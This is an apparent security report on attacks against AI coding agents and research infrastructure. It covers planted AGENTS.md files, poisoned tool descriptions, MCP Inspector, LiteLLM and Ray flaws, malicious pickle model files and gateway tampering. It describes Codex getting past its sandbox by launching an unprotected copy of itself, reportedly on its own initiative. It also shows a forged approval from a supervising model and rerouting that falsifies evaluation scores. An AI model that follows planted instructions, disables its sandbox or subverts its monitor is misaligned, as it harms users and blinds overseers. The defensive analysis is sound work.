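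Developers use AGENTS.md files to give coding agents notes about a project, such as how to run its tests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks for the file in the folder where it starts and treats the contents as instructions. Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md, and it looks in every folder above the current one, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

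This works well in a project folder, where the developers wrote the file or could review it. But a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click from the user, under a name the site's owner chooses. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried this with harmless text. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked first. Operating systems warn people before running a program from the internet, but a text file triggers no such warning. The file becomes dangerous only when an agent reads it, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish an attacker's instructions from the developer's when both arrive as text.

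Forever Security tested the customer's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Most of the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but one section near the end contained the attack. Codex followed the instructions in that section and added a tool server to its own settings. The command for starting that server installed the malicious package. The settings applied to the whole machine, so later Codex sessions in any folder would have loaded the same server.

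Codex's sandbox blocked network access, but the agent started a second copy of itself with the protections turned off. David writes that the planted file contained the instruction to do this, but KIberblick quotes Forever Security as saying that the model wrote the option itself. If the second account is right, a scanner that searches instruction files for attempts to disable a sandbox might find nothing.

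The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and Forever Security ran the real package only once. It's unclear how much harm the original file could have done, because the package came from a campaign against Windows machines but the planted file relied on a program that exists only on macOS.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote an instruction file meant to make the agent change the project setting that determines which server receives its requests. Once the agent changed it, the agent sent its requests to the researchers' server, along with the user's login token. The researchers used the token to access Anthropic's service as that user. Their server could also have answered later requests with commands for the agent to run.

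The agent changed the setting in about half of the attempts, and code ran in the same session in about a fifth. We can't use these results to rank the two agents because the tests used different files and had different goals. A success rate of one half also understates the risk, since a planted file stays in the folder until somebody deletes it. If each session had an independent one-half chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n sessions would be 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, or about 88% after three sessions and 97% after five.

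The number of people exposed is harder to estimate. Forever Security found that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads, but elsewhere in its report it says that half of companies have employees who use such assistants at all. The company sells protection against this kind of attack, and nobody outside it has checked the figures.

OpenAI and Anthropic bear more responsibility than Forever Security suggests. It argues that they have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended. But an agent could ignore instruction files in Downloads, or show the user each new or changed file and ask whether to follow it. It could also keep its settings where its own commands cannot change them. Ignoring files in Downloads would barely inconvenience users. Asking about every changed file would interrupt people on busy projects, and some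 would soon approve changes without reading them.

Attackers can also exploit tool descriptions. A tool server sends the agent a short description of each tool to help the model decide when to use it, but the user may see only the tool's name. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a tool for adding numbers whose description contained hidden instructions to read private files. The agent followed them and passed the contents to the tool as an extra input. The server's owner can also change a description after the user has approved the tool. To guard against this, an agent can show the full description at approval, record its hash and ask for approval again if the hash changes, though this means another prompt after each legitimate update.

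Careless documentation can mislead an agent even if no attacker wrote it. Some websites publish an llms.txt file to guide AI systems through their documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found that these files on 120 domains referred to names nobody had claimed. An attacker who claims one of these names can control what an agent finds when it follows the reference.

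### Flaws in agent development kits

An agent can also be unsafe because the software around the model has ordinary bugs. OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Coding Environment Expose Developers to Code Execution* (2026), a short AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists flaws in Cursor that exposed saved keys and let attackers run code. Some remained unfixed in April 2026.

In December 2025, the maintainers of LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, disclosed a flaw of this kind as CVE-2025-68664, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The flaw involves serialization, which converts a program's objects into plain data that the program can store and later turn back into objects. LangChain marks its own stored objects with a reserved label, "lc". When it loads data with that label, it builds the object that the data describes.

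The function that saved data didn't check whether ordinary content already contained the label. An attacker could plant instructions, like those in the previous examples, to get a model to put a labelled structure in the metadata that usually accompanies its reply. Some LangChain features save and reload replies automatically, for instance while streaming output to a user. On reloading, LangChain would treat the attacker's structure as one of its own objects.

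The structure could refer to a secret in an environment variable, and by default the loading function filled in its value. The structure could also make LangChain create objects from a set of trusted packages with settings the attacker chose. Creating some of these objects causes a network request, which could carry a secret to the attacker. In an evaluation, the model under test writes the replies that the software loads, so if a team used the vulnerable library and kept its API keys in environment variables, the model's output could have exposed those keys.

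LangChain repaired the flaw in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of its core package. The saving function now escapes the label when it occurs in ordinary content, so the loader treats that content as plain data. The maintainers also made loading stricter. By default, the loader now builds only objects on an approved list, does not read environment variables and rejects a type of template that could run code. The approved list would limit the harm from a similar mistake elsewhere. The stricter defaults broke some existing programs, whose developers had to list the objects they needed.

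### Restricting extensions and agents

An approved extension list lets a laboratory decide which extensions its staff can install. Visual Studio Code supports such lists by publisher, extension and version. The laboratory has to pay someone to review requests, and researchers have to wait for new tools, but the list blocks unknown extensions, including those whose names only look familiar. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* describes editors that recommended extensions under names nobody had registered on Open VSX. The security company Koi registered the name of a PostgreSQL database extension and uploaded a harmless placeholder, which people installed more than 500 times. Cursor, Windsurf and Google have since fixed their editors.

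An approved list would not have stopped the Cursor marketplace attack, because Claude Code would have been on the list. Fixing the version number would not have helped someone who installed that version after the attacker had replaced the file. A list that records a hash for each approved file would have caught the change, but somebody must update it for every release. Turning off automatic updates and waiting a day before updating would also have been enough here, though this can delay urgent fixes, as it can for packages.

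The marketplace gives a verified badge to publishers who have shown that they control a particular web domain. Users can check for the badge in a few seconds, which helps them avoid impostors such as a false PostgreSQL publisher. Installing extensions only from verified publishers also excludes some good ones by individual programmers who never applied for a badge. The badge gives no assurance about the code, so it does not protect users when an attacker replaces a genuine publisher's file.

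Separate machines or containers can limit the damage from extensions and agents. A researcher might give an agent a container that holds one project folder and a short-lived key for one model. A planted instruction could then expose that project but not her other work. Setting this up takes time, especially when the agent needs specialised hardware or large datasets, and moving files in and out is a nuisance. People therefore often connect the container to their whole home folder, which removes most of the benefit. Some extensions also run outside the container, in the part of the editor that stays on the researcher's own machine.

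The agent must not be able to turn off the boundary. In the Codex test, the agent got around its built-in sandbox by starting another copy of itself. A virtual machine with network rules set from outside would still have restricted the second copy. Renting separate machines from a cloud provider adds another company that attackers can target. Attackers reached Fireworks's research machines through the provider that hosted them.

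Approval prompts ask a person before the agent takes a risky action. KIberblick reports that they stopped about half of the attempts against Claude Code, although the agent also refused some requests itself, and the published figures don't separate the two. Frequent prompts slow researchers down and train them to click "yes". Laboratories can reduce this problem by reserving prompts for a few actions, such as changing the agent's own settings, adding a tool server, installing a package or sending data to a new address. A person may still approve a harmful command that looks routine. Nobody is available to answer prompts during overnight evaluations, so the agent should treat silence as a refusal, although this will stop some long runs halfway.

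The easiest precaution is to start agents only in a known project folder, never in Downloads or the home folder. KIberblick also recommends checking those two folders for stray instruction files and the agent's settings for unfamiliar tool servers. Both checks take minutes, but people forget them, so a laboratory would do better to run them automatically on every machine.

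## Debuggers, inspectors and model-file loaders

A developer who writes a tool server for an AI agent needs to see what the server does when a model calls it. She usually uses an inspector, a small web server on her own machine that she opens in her browser. Notebooks, training dashboards and log viewers often work the same way. Because nothing leaves her computer, she tends to think of these tools as private.

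### How a web page reaches a local server

A computer can send network messages to itself through the address 127.0.0.1, usually called localhost. A server that listens only on this address doesn't accept connections from other machines. But the developer's browser runs on the same machine, and a script on a site she visits, such as one in a blog post or an advertisement, can make the browser send a request to localhost.

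Browsers limit the damage with the same-origin policy. A page's origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port number from which it loaded, and the policy normally stops a script from reading replies from any other origin. The script can still send simple requests to other origins, and if one of those requests is enough to start a program, the attacker doesn't need to read the reply.

DNS rebinding gets around the browser's same-origin policy. It exploits the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a site's name into a numerical address. After the attacker's page loads, the attacker changes the site's DNS record to point to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to refer to itself. The script's next request goes to the developer's machine, but because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site. Keeping a server on localhost doesn't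 prevent the attack because, as Resecurity's *Ray CVE-2025-62593* explains, the victim's browser makes the connection. The request still carries the attacker's domain name in its Host header, so a server can protect itself by rejecting requests for names it doesn't recognise.

### The flaw in MCP Inspector

Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to tools. MCP Inspector is Anthropic's debugging tool for these servers. The security company Tenable reported that it had more than 38,000 downloads a week. The Inspector consists of a browser page where the developer tries out a server's tools and a proxy that passes messages between the page and the server.

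The proxy also starts the server. Tool servers on a developer's machine often communicate through standard input and output, the channels that command-line programs use. A web page can't start a program or use those channels, so it sends the proxy a command and the proxy runs it.

Before version 0.14.1, the proxy ran any command it received without checking who had sent it. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, classifies the error as missing authentication and rates its severity 9.4 out of 10. Tenable found that the proxy listened on every network connection by default, so anyone on the same office network could send it commands. It also accepted requests from any website by default, so a developer who visited a malicious page while the Inspector was running could lose control of her machine without clicking on anything.

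A developer might not have known that the Inspector was running, because the quick-start guide for Anthropic's Python library recommended a command, "mcp dev", that started it automatically, according to Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*. Lumelsky demonstrated an attack that relied on some browsers' failure to block requests from public websites to the address 0.0.0.0, which can reach the user's own machine. This weakness was about 19 years old, and Chromium and Firefox still had it in mid-2025. Fixing the browsers would have blocked this route but not DNS rebinding or access through the open network port, so the Inspector itself needed to be fixed.

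Anthropic learned of the flaw on 26 March 2025, and Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported it again on 18 April. By 13 June, when OSV published its entry, users could upgrade to version 0.14.1, which changed the unsafe defaults. The proxy now creates a secret session token at startup and rejects requests without it. It listens only on localhost and accepts requests only from the Inspector's own page. Lumelsky adds that it checks the Host header, which blocks DNS rebinding.

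The token is the most important of these changes because a malicious page cannot read or guess it, whichever route the page's request takes. Jupyter notebooks use the same method. Developers can still turn the token off, but the setting's name begins with "DANGEROUSLY", which should discourage casual use. The name also makes the setting easy to search for in a laboratory's code.

Old copies of the Inspector are hard to find because projects often install their own. A developer who updates the main copy may still have vulnerable versions in other folders. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* counted 560 Inspectors visible on the internet but could not determine their versions. The count also misses copies on laptops, which a malicious web page could still reach.

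### The same error on shared servers

LiteLLM's gateway can connect models to tool servers and lets users preview a server before saving it. The gateway has to start the server to preview it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), two of the gateway's endpoints (addresses that accept a particular kind of request) accepted a full configuration from the user, including the command to run. The gateway then ran that command with its own privileges.

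Unlike MCP Inspector, the LiteLLM gateway required a key, but it accepted any valid key without checking whether the user had permission to start programs. A contractor with a key meant only for calling a model, or anyone who had stolen that key, could run programs on the machine that held the whole team's provider keys.

The flaw affected versions from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7. For teams that couldn't upgrade immediately, GitHub's *GHSA-v4p8-mg3p-g94g* (2026) suggested blocking the two endpoints at the server in front of the gateway, which disables only the preview. Some teams may have been running LiteLLM without realising it, because it came inside other products. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42271* lists Ansible Automation Platform and OpenShift AI among them.

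Severity scores were a poor guide to urgency here. GitLab gives the flaw 9.9 under version 3.1 of the scoring system, but OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) gives it 8.7 under version 4. A team that treats only scores of 9 and above as emergencies would respond immediately only if it used the first score. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. By then, researchers had also found that a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses, could let a request bypass the key check, so teams had to update both LiteLLM and Starlette.

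Ray has a similar problem on a much larger scale. It is an open-source system, maintained with the company Anyscale, that spreads Python work such as model training across many machines. Its dashboard shows running jobs, and the same server accepts new ones. A job can contain any code, and for years Ray accepted jobs from anyone who could reach the server.

This behaviour is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's maintainers dispute that it is a flaw. They say that Ray belongs in a strictly controlled network, where everyone who can reach the server has permission to use it. That design makes sense for a well-isolated cluster, but it leaves users who misconfigure their network with no other protection.

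Many users left their Ray servers exposed. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes two waves of attacks. In the first, which Oligo made public in March 2024, attackers used thousands of exposed servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets. By the second, in November 2025, Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, although the same article elsewhere gives the figure as more than 200,000. Some of these were honeypots, which researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

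The attackers in the second wave submitted jobs as an ordinary user would. When a job failed, they read the error messages in the dashboard and corrected their code. They used Ray's scheduler to copy their malware to every machine in a cluster. They kept processor use to about 60% to avoid notice and ran the mining program in a way that Ray didn't measure. On one cluster, the dashboard showed no GPU use while the miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Operators should therefore also check usage with a tool that runs outside the cluster's software.

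Most of these attackers wanted computing power, but they could reach far more valuable things. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. An attacker with that access could also sabotage training by altering a file that a later job would load.

Running Ray only on a laptop didn't make it safe. To block web pages, Ray rejected requests whose User-Agent header, which identifies the sending program, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers do. But Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that web standards let a script change this header. Firefox and Safari allow the change, while Chrome does not. A malicious page could combine a changed header with DNS rebinding to submit a job to a developer's local copy of Ray. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), a malicious advertisement would work too,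 so avoiding suspicious sites is not enough.

In November 2025, Ray 2.52.0 replaced the header check with proper controls on a request's origin. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Version 2.52.0 also introduced session tokens but left them off by default. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists that default as a separate flaw, *CVE-2025-34351*. In August 2026, Anyscale was still working towards turning tokens on by default. The change is probably harder for Ray than for MCP Inspector, because many organisations have scripts that submit jobs automatically, and each script would need the token. Ray could require tokens in new installations first, since those have no existing scripts to break.

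### How loading a file can run code

An attacker who can't send a request to any of these servers may still be able to supply a file. Researchers constantly download models and datasets, many of which are stored in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects.

A pickle file is a small program, and loading it means running its instructions one after another on a simple virtual machine built into Python. Most instructions place numbers and text on a stack, a temporary list of values. The GLOBAL instruction imports a Python module and finds a function in it by name. REDUCE then calls the function with values from the stack. An ordinary model file uses these two instructions to rebuild objects such as an ordered dictionary of the model's layers. A malicious file uses them to call a function that runs system commands, and it can then rebuild the real model so that the researcher sees nothing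 unusual.

PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, adopted pickle in 2018, and much of the industry followed. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) identifies loading functions that use pickle in five major libraries: PyTorch, NumPy, Joblib, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo. People often store datasets in NumPy and Joblib files, so the danger extends to datasets as well as models. NumPy's loader reduces this danger by rejecting pickled objects unless the user allows them.

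### What PyTorch's weights_only setting restricts

PyTorch's loading function, torch.load, has a setting called weights_only. When this is on, the loader still reads the pickle program, but it allows only functions on an approved list, mainly those needed to rebuild tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights). If the program refers to any other function, loading stops with an error. The setting was off by default until PyTorch 2.6.0, so users of earlier versions had to turn it on themselves.

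The approved list excludes some harmless models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites a test in which the setting rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face, or about 15%. Some popular libraries, including NeMo, therefore turn the setting off or tell users to do so. When Liu and colleagues reported two unsafe loading routes to NVIDIA, the company fixed one and postponed the other for a year, saying that a fix would make the software unusable. PyTorch lets users add individual functions to the approved list, which is safer than turning the restriction off, but somebody has to check that each one is harmless.

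In April 2025, Ji'an Zhou showed that a file could run code even with the setting on. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity at 9.3. PyTorch's documentation had described loading with the setting on as safe, according to GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), so users who followed that advice were still exposed.

The attack used TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's calculations along with its weights. PyTorch loaded TorchScript files through a separate engine with more than 2,000 built-in operations, and weights_only did not restrict that engine. Black Hat's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025) summarises a talk in which the discoverers explained that two of these operations could read and write files. An attacker who can write files can usually run code, for example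 by adding a startup file like the one in the March LiteLLM attack. The researchers confirmed the method worked against vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, two libraries that laboratories commonly use to run models.

PyTorch's model-file loader had a security flaw because it applied a safety setting to only one of its two loading routes. A loader in safe mode should identify the file type first and reject any type it cannot restrict. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, but many projects had pinned an older version and stayed vulnerable long afterward. A laboratory that pins versions should therefore check them regularly against lists of known flaws.

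### How safetensors avoids the problem

Safetensors is a file format that stores only tensors. Each file begins with a header listing every tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file holds the numbers. The loader reads the header, checks that the positions make sense and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for finding or calling a function, so it needs no list of approved functions.

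A safetensors loader can still have ordinary programming errors, such as mishandling a badly formed header, but the format is simple enough for reviewers to check thoroughly. The file may also contain harmful weights, such as those of a model trained to misbehave. A signature would show only who signed the file and that nobody had changed it since.

The main drawback of safetensors is that it stores only tensors. A training checkpoint (a saved state from which training can resume) may also contain random-number states, settings and custom Python objects. Developers have to store these separately in a plain format such as JSON and write code to restore them. Many have not done so, and Liu and colleagues report that pickle is still the dominant format in practice.

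### How well scanners detect malicious files

Model hubs try to make pickle files safer by scanning them. Most scanners read the instructions without running them and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. But Python has thousands of library functions, and many call a dangerous function internally. For example, a test file in *PickleBall (2025)* used pathlib, a standard Python module, instead of the usual file functions to write to a location the attacker chose. ModelScan, a widely used scanner, missed it because pathlib was not on its list.

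Liu and colleagues searched Python and three common libraries for such functions and found 133 that an attacker could use. They tested four scanners, including two that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files. The best one missed 89% of the functions, and the others missed nearly all.

The scanners also failed to look inside many files. All four missed 19 of the 22 loading routes that Liu and colleagues identified, even though the test files contained an obviously dangerous command. For instance, Joblib can compress a file when saving it. The compressed file still loads normally, but the scanners couldn't read it. The researchers also found nine ways to make scanning software fail with an error, and seven of them got a malicious file past every scanner. A scanner should reject any file that it cannot read to the end. Some vendors have since improved their products, so these results describe the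 2025 versions.

Pradhan and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026. They inserted malicious code into 1,000 models in each of three ways and used 3,000 harmless models for comparison. They tested PickleScan, ModelScan and PyTorch's weights_only setting, along with Fickling, which flags any function that isn't on a list of safe ones, and ModelTracer, which loads the file and monitors what it does.

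| Tool | Malicious files detected, of 3,000 | Harmless files flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| weights_only | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling detected every malicious file but also flagged 94.5% of harmless ones, so its warnings are weak evidence that a file is malicious. If a fraction p of files is malicious, and a scanner flags a share d of those and a share f of harmless files, the chance that a flagged file is malicious is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). If one file in a thousand is malicious, a file flagged by Fickling (d = 1 and f = 0.945) has about a 0.106% chance of being malicious, barely higher than the 0.1% before the scan. Researchers who saw a warning on almost every file would soon ignore the warnings.

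ModelTracer did best overall, but it has to run the malicious code to detect it, which is acceptable only in an isolated environment that the laboratory can discard afterwards. ModelTracer can also miss code that waits for a particular date or checks whether it is running on a test machine. In *PickleBall*'s test, it missed the pathlib file because it doesn't classify writing a file as malicious.

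The 3,000 malicious files are also less varied than one might expect, because Pradhan and colleagues built each of the three groups from only 20 pieces of malicious code. A scanner that fails on one pattern can therefore fail on a thousand files. The zeros for PickleScan and ModelScan show that these methods defeat both scanners completely, but not that the scanners miss every malicious file in circulation. Liu and colleagues found that both detected the most familiar kind.

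All 961 malicious files that weights_only missed came from one method, in which the victim first installs a malicious package that replaces a function on the approved list. The loader then lets the model file call that function. This result is weaker evidence against PyTorch than it seems, because anyone who has persuaded a researcher to install a malicious package can already run code on her machine. But the method makes an attack harder to spot, because the model file looks harmless without the package. Five scanners on Hugging Face passed a sample file of this kind.

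### Code that comes with a model

Some model pages ask users to install packages. Pradhan and colleagues found a list of required packages in 31 of the 3,000 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face. That is only about 1%, but researchers are used to following such instructions, and a request from an attacker would look no different. A laboratory can handle these packages like any others, by installing them only from its private mirror and after a waiting period.

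Some models also come with their own Python code. Safetensors stores the weights but not the program that uses them, and a model with a new design may need a program that standard libraries don't yet include. Its publisher can put the code next to the weights, and the loader will import it if the user agrees, which in Hugging Face's Transformers library means turning on the trust_remote_code option. The code then runs with all the user's permissions, even if the weights are in a safe format.

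A researcher who needs a model that comes with its own code should read that code and pin the exact commit she read, so that she doesn't run later changes without reviewing them. Reading the code takes time, and a reviewer may overlook a well-hidden attack. For popular models, it is often better to wait until a standard library includes the design, because the library's maintainers will then have reviewed the code. An evaluation team that has to test a model on the day of its release can't wait, so it needs to run the whole model in isolation.

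### Design rules for local tools and loaders

An inspector should require authentication from the moment it starts, including on localhost. If it creates a token and passes it to its own page automatically, the developer hardly notices. Scripts need more work because they have to receive the token safely, and people may copy it into shared files or logs. Creating a new token at each start makes old copies useless. On a shared server, the token should also identify the user so the server can check that user's permissions.

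The tool should check each request's Origin and Host headers against a short list of expected names. Browsers don't let scripts forge these headers, unlike the User-Agent header that Ray relied on. But a program outside a browser can set them to anything, so the check can only supplement authentication.

No unauthenticated request should be able to start a process. A safer design also limits requests to servers that the developer has already set up, so that someone with a stolen token can't run arbitrary commands. This would be inconvenient in an inspector, where developers constantly try new servers, but the tool could ask for confirmation in the terminal before running a new command. A shared gateway can start previews in a separate sandbox that holds no provider keys.

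Researchers should open unknown files in a disposable environment with no keys and no network connection. For a pickled model, they can load the file there, save its tensors as safetensors and copy only the new file to their normal machines. The conversion takes time and temporarily needs twice the storage, which is a nuisance for models of several hundred gigabytes, but one conversion can serve the whole laboratory. A model that depends on its own code must always run in the isolated environment. The team should also compute the model's scores outside that environment, where the model's code cannot change them.

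## Model gateways and access keys

Computing scores in a safe place helps only if the model's answers arrive there unchanged. In larger teams, those answers often pass through a model gateway, which also stores the models' access keys.

### What a gateway does with a request

A harness that calls a model through LiteLLM's gateway sends a prompt, a model name and a virtual key, which the gateway has issued to a user or team. The gateway looks up the key to find its owner, permissions and remaining budget. It finds the model name in its settings, converts the request to the right provider's format, adds the provider's real key and sends the request on. The reply comes back through the gateway, which may log it or run checks on it before passing it to the harness.

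Botmonster Tech's *Route Ollama, vLLM, OpenAI through one LiteLLM API* (2026) recommends using a gateway partly because a team can swap models without changing the program that calls them. This is useful for a product team, but in an evaluation it means that the model name in the harness's settings doesn't determine which model answers. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the harness's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which handles the text in readable form before sending it to the provider over a second encrypted connection.

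A gateway may hold a key for every provider the team uses, a database password and, if it also connects models to tools, access tokens for those tools. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that LiteLLM's settings file stores provider keys in plain text. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database, but the secret that decrypts them is on the same machine, so anyone who can run code there can recover them all.

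The master key is the administrator's credential. Its holder can issue virtual keys, change where requests for a model are sent, and use every provider account through the gateway. If an intruder has only used these powers, the team can shut them out by changing the master key and deleting any virtual keys they created. If the intruder has run code on the gateway's machine, they may also have copied the provider keys, which can work outside the gateway, so the team has to replace each one. A team should assume the intruder has run code, because LiteLLM lets administrators start tool servers on that machine. Obsidian Security advises treating an administrator account as access to the machine.

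### How ordinary users could become administrators

Obsidian Security found three flaws in the LiteLLM gateway that together let a user with the default low-privilege role take over the machine it runs on. Obsidian rates the combination 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-47101, concerned a list of permitted endpoints that LiteLLM can attach to a virtual key. A key should reach only the endpoints that are on its list and that the user's role also allows. LiteLLM made two checks. The first passed any endpoint that either the role or the list allowed, and the second passed any endpoint on the list. The key could therefore reach exactly the endpoints on its list, whatever the user's role. Users could write the list themselves when they created a key, and LiteLLM stored whatever they wrote.

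The second flaw, CVE-2026-47102, let users who could reach a certain endpoint edit every field of their own record, including their role, so they could make themselves administrators. Someone who administered a single organisation on the gateway could do this without using the first flaw. LiteLLM now checks permission for each field.

The third, CVE-2026-40217, was in custom guardrails, short Python programs that administrators upload to check requests and replies. LiteLLM was supposed to give these programs only a few safe functions. But Python adds all its built-in functions unless the developer explicitly removes them, so an uploaded program could do anything the gateway could. LiteLLM now requires administrator rights to upload one and runs it in a restricted form of Python.

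In each case, one part of the program relied on another to check the user's rights. The tool-server preview flaw, CVE-2026-42271, came from a similar missing check. Obsidian Security reported its findings on 19 February 2026, and LiteLLM released the last fix in version 1.83.14 on 25 April, 65 days later. A patch merged within five days required administrator rights for guardrails, but users could still promote themselves until April.

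Many gateways were open to much simpler attacks. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes research at the security company Wiz, first presented at the DEF CON conference, on 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet. About 295 (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no login. LiteLLM used to treat every visitor as an administrator when no login was set up, but this default has since changed. A gateway should refuse to start until its operator has set a unique master key.

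Shriki also describes CVE-2026-59822, a flaw in how LiteLLM checked users of its tool connections. Some of these users log in with a token from an outside service such as GitHub. LiteLLM can't verify these tokens itself, so it accepted any token it didn't recognise and left the outside service to check it. But it opened a session without waiting for that check, so an intruder with a meaningless token could use any tool server that the team had made available to all keys. LiteLLM has fixed the flaw, but attackers had already used it against Wiz's honeypots, and CISA lists it as exploited.

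Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes attackers who tried the default master key on gateways and asked them to test a connection to the attackers' own server, using the gateway's master key as the password. A connection test should send credentials only to approved addresses and never be able to send the gateway's own secrets. Palmer's *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (October 2026) reports two more LiteLLM flaws, so operators need to keep upgrading.

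### Changing answers before the harness sees them

Obsidian Security then showed what an attacker who controls a gateway could do. In the demonstration, a developer used Claude Code through LiteLLM in a mode where a model, rather than the developer, approves each action. The researchers added a callback, a piece of code that LiteLLM runs on every request and reply. When the developer typed "hello", the callback replaced the model's reply with a command the researchers had chosen. Claude Code sent the command to the approving model for a safety check. That request also went through the gateway, and the callback altered it so that the command appeared to be allowed. Claude Code then ran the command on the developer's machine, and the callback removed the traces from the next request to the provider.

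The forged command never reached the model, so training the model to resist hostile instructions would not have helped. The approval step failed because it used the same gateway as the agent. A laboratory that has one model supervise another should therefore connect the supervisor by a separate route.

An attacker who controlled the gateway could also falsify an evaluation. Suppose a new model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, an older model solves 20%, and the laboratory adds safeguards once a model reaches 50%. If the gateway sends a share r of the tasks to the older model, the expected score is 0.6(1 − r) + 0.2r. Rerouting just over a quarter of the tasks would bring the expected score below 50%, and the harness would record nothing unusual. The attacker could be more precise by rewriting answers, either to spoil the few successes that matter most or to replace harmful answers with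 refusals so that a model looks safer.

A gateway can distort evaluation results even when nobody has attacked it. Many gateways can send a request to a second model when the first is busy, which keeps a product running but mixes two models' answers in an evaluation. A guardrail that blocks harmful requests can make the model behind it seem more cautious than it is. Evaluation teams should turn off fallback to other models and test with guardrails only when the guardrails are part of what they want to measure. Without fallback, some runs will stop with an error when a model is overloaded, and someone will have to restart them.

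### METR's two incidents

METR's losses in March 2026 came from a single provider key, with no gateway involved. METR suspects that the attacker found its researcher's server by searching public records of newly issued website certificates for names that suggested AI agents. After getting an agent to reveal the provider key, the attacker added their own SSH key so they could return to the server. They used $600,000 of credits over three weeks, or nearly $29,000 a day.

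Nobody noticed the theft, mainly because it looked like METR's normal research. When the provider refused requests for exceeding its rate limit, METR's internal dashboard didn't show this to all users, which might have alerted someone. At the time, nobody could set a spending limit on this kind of key.

The stolen key worked only for public models, which prevented a much worse loss. METR keeps separate credentials for its more sensitive access, which includes hidden chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which developers keep private). The researcher whose server the attacker entered had none of these credentials. If one key had covered everything, the attacker could have queried an unreleased model for three weeks.

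METR revoked all the researcher's access, replaced the credentials on the server and wiped the researcher's laptop. Its security consultant, Calif, confirmed its findings and carried out a separate assessment. METR found no sign that the attacker had taken anything else.

In May, after a tip that attackers were targeting it, METR switched off nearly all its public services. These included the faulty endpoint behind its transcript viewer, which let visitors run database queries that were supposed to return only public data. METR put the endpoint back online a few days later without noticing the bug. The attackers had probed the endpoint before METR learned of the campaign and did not try again. METR considers it highly unlikely that they reached the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, locate the transcripts and download them without triggering an error message.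 The endpoint was read-only, so an intruder could have copied unpublished results through it but not changed them. METR now runs its public applications in a separate environment from its internal systems.

### The Braintrust breach

Laboratories also give keys to outside companies. Customers use Braintrust's platform to evaluate and monitor their AI systems, and Braintrust stores their provider keys so that it can call models for them. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that hackers got into one of the company's Amazon cloud accounts, which held such keys. Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May 2026, after someone reported suspicious behaviour, and emailed its customers the next day.

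Braintrust recommended "as a precaution" that all customers replace any organisation-level provider keys they had used with the platform, according to a notice quoted in Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*. Customers who had given Braintrust the key their whole research team used had to update every program that relied on it. A separate key for Braintrust, with its own spending limit, would have left them only that key to replace and capped their possible loss. The chain of thefts at Cursor, which started with the Fireworks key, is another reason to restrict any key that an outside company holds.

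### Limiting what a stolen key can do

A key that expires limits how long a thief can use it. A one-day key would have ended the METR theft within a day if the attacker had held nothing else, but this attacker could also log in to the server and could have collected each new key as it arrived. Expiry therefore helps most when keys leak into logs, files or old agent records. It complicates evaluations that run for several days, because the harness has to renew its key midway. The service that issues new keys also becomes a target. METR has shortened the life of its credentials since the incidents.

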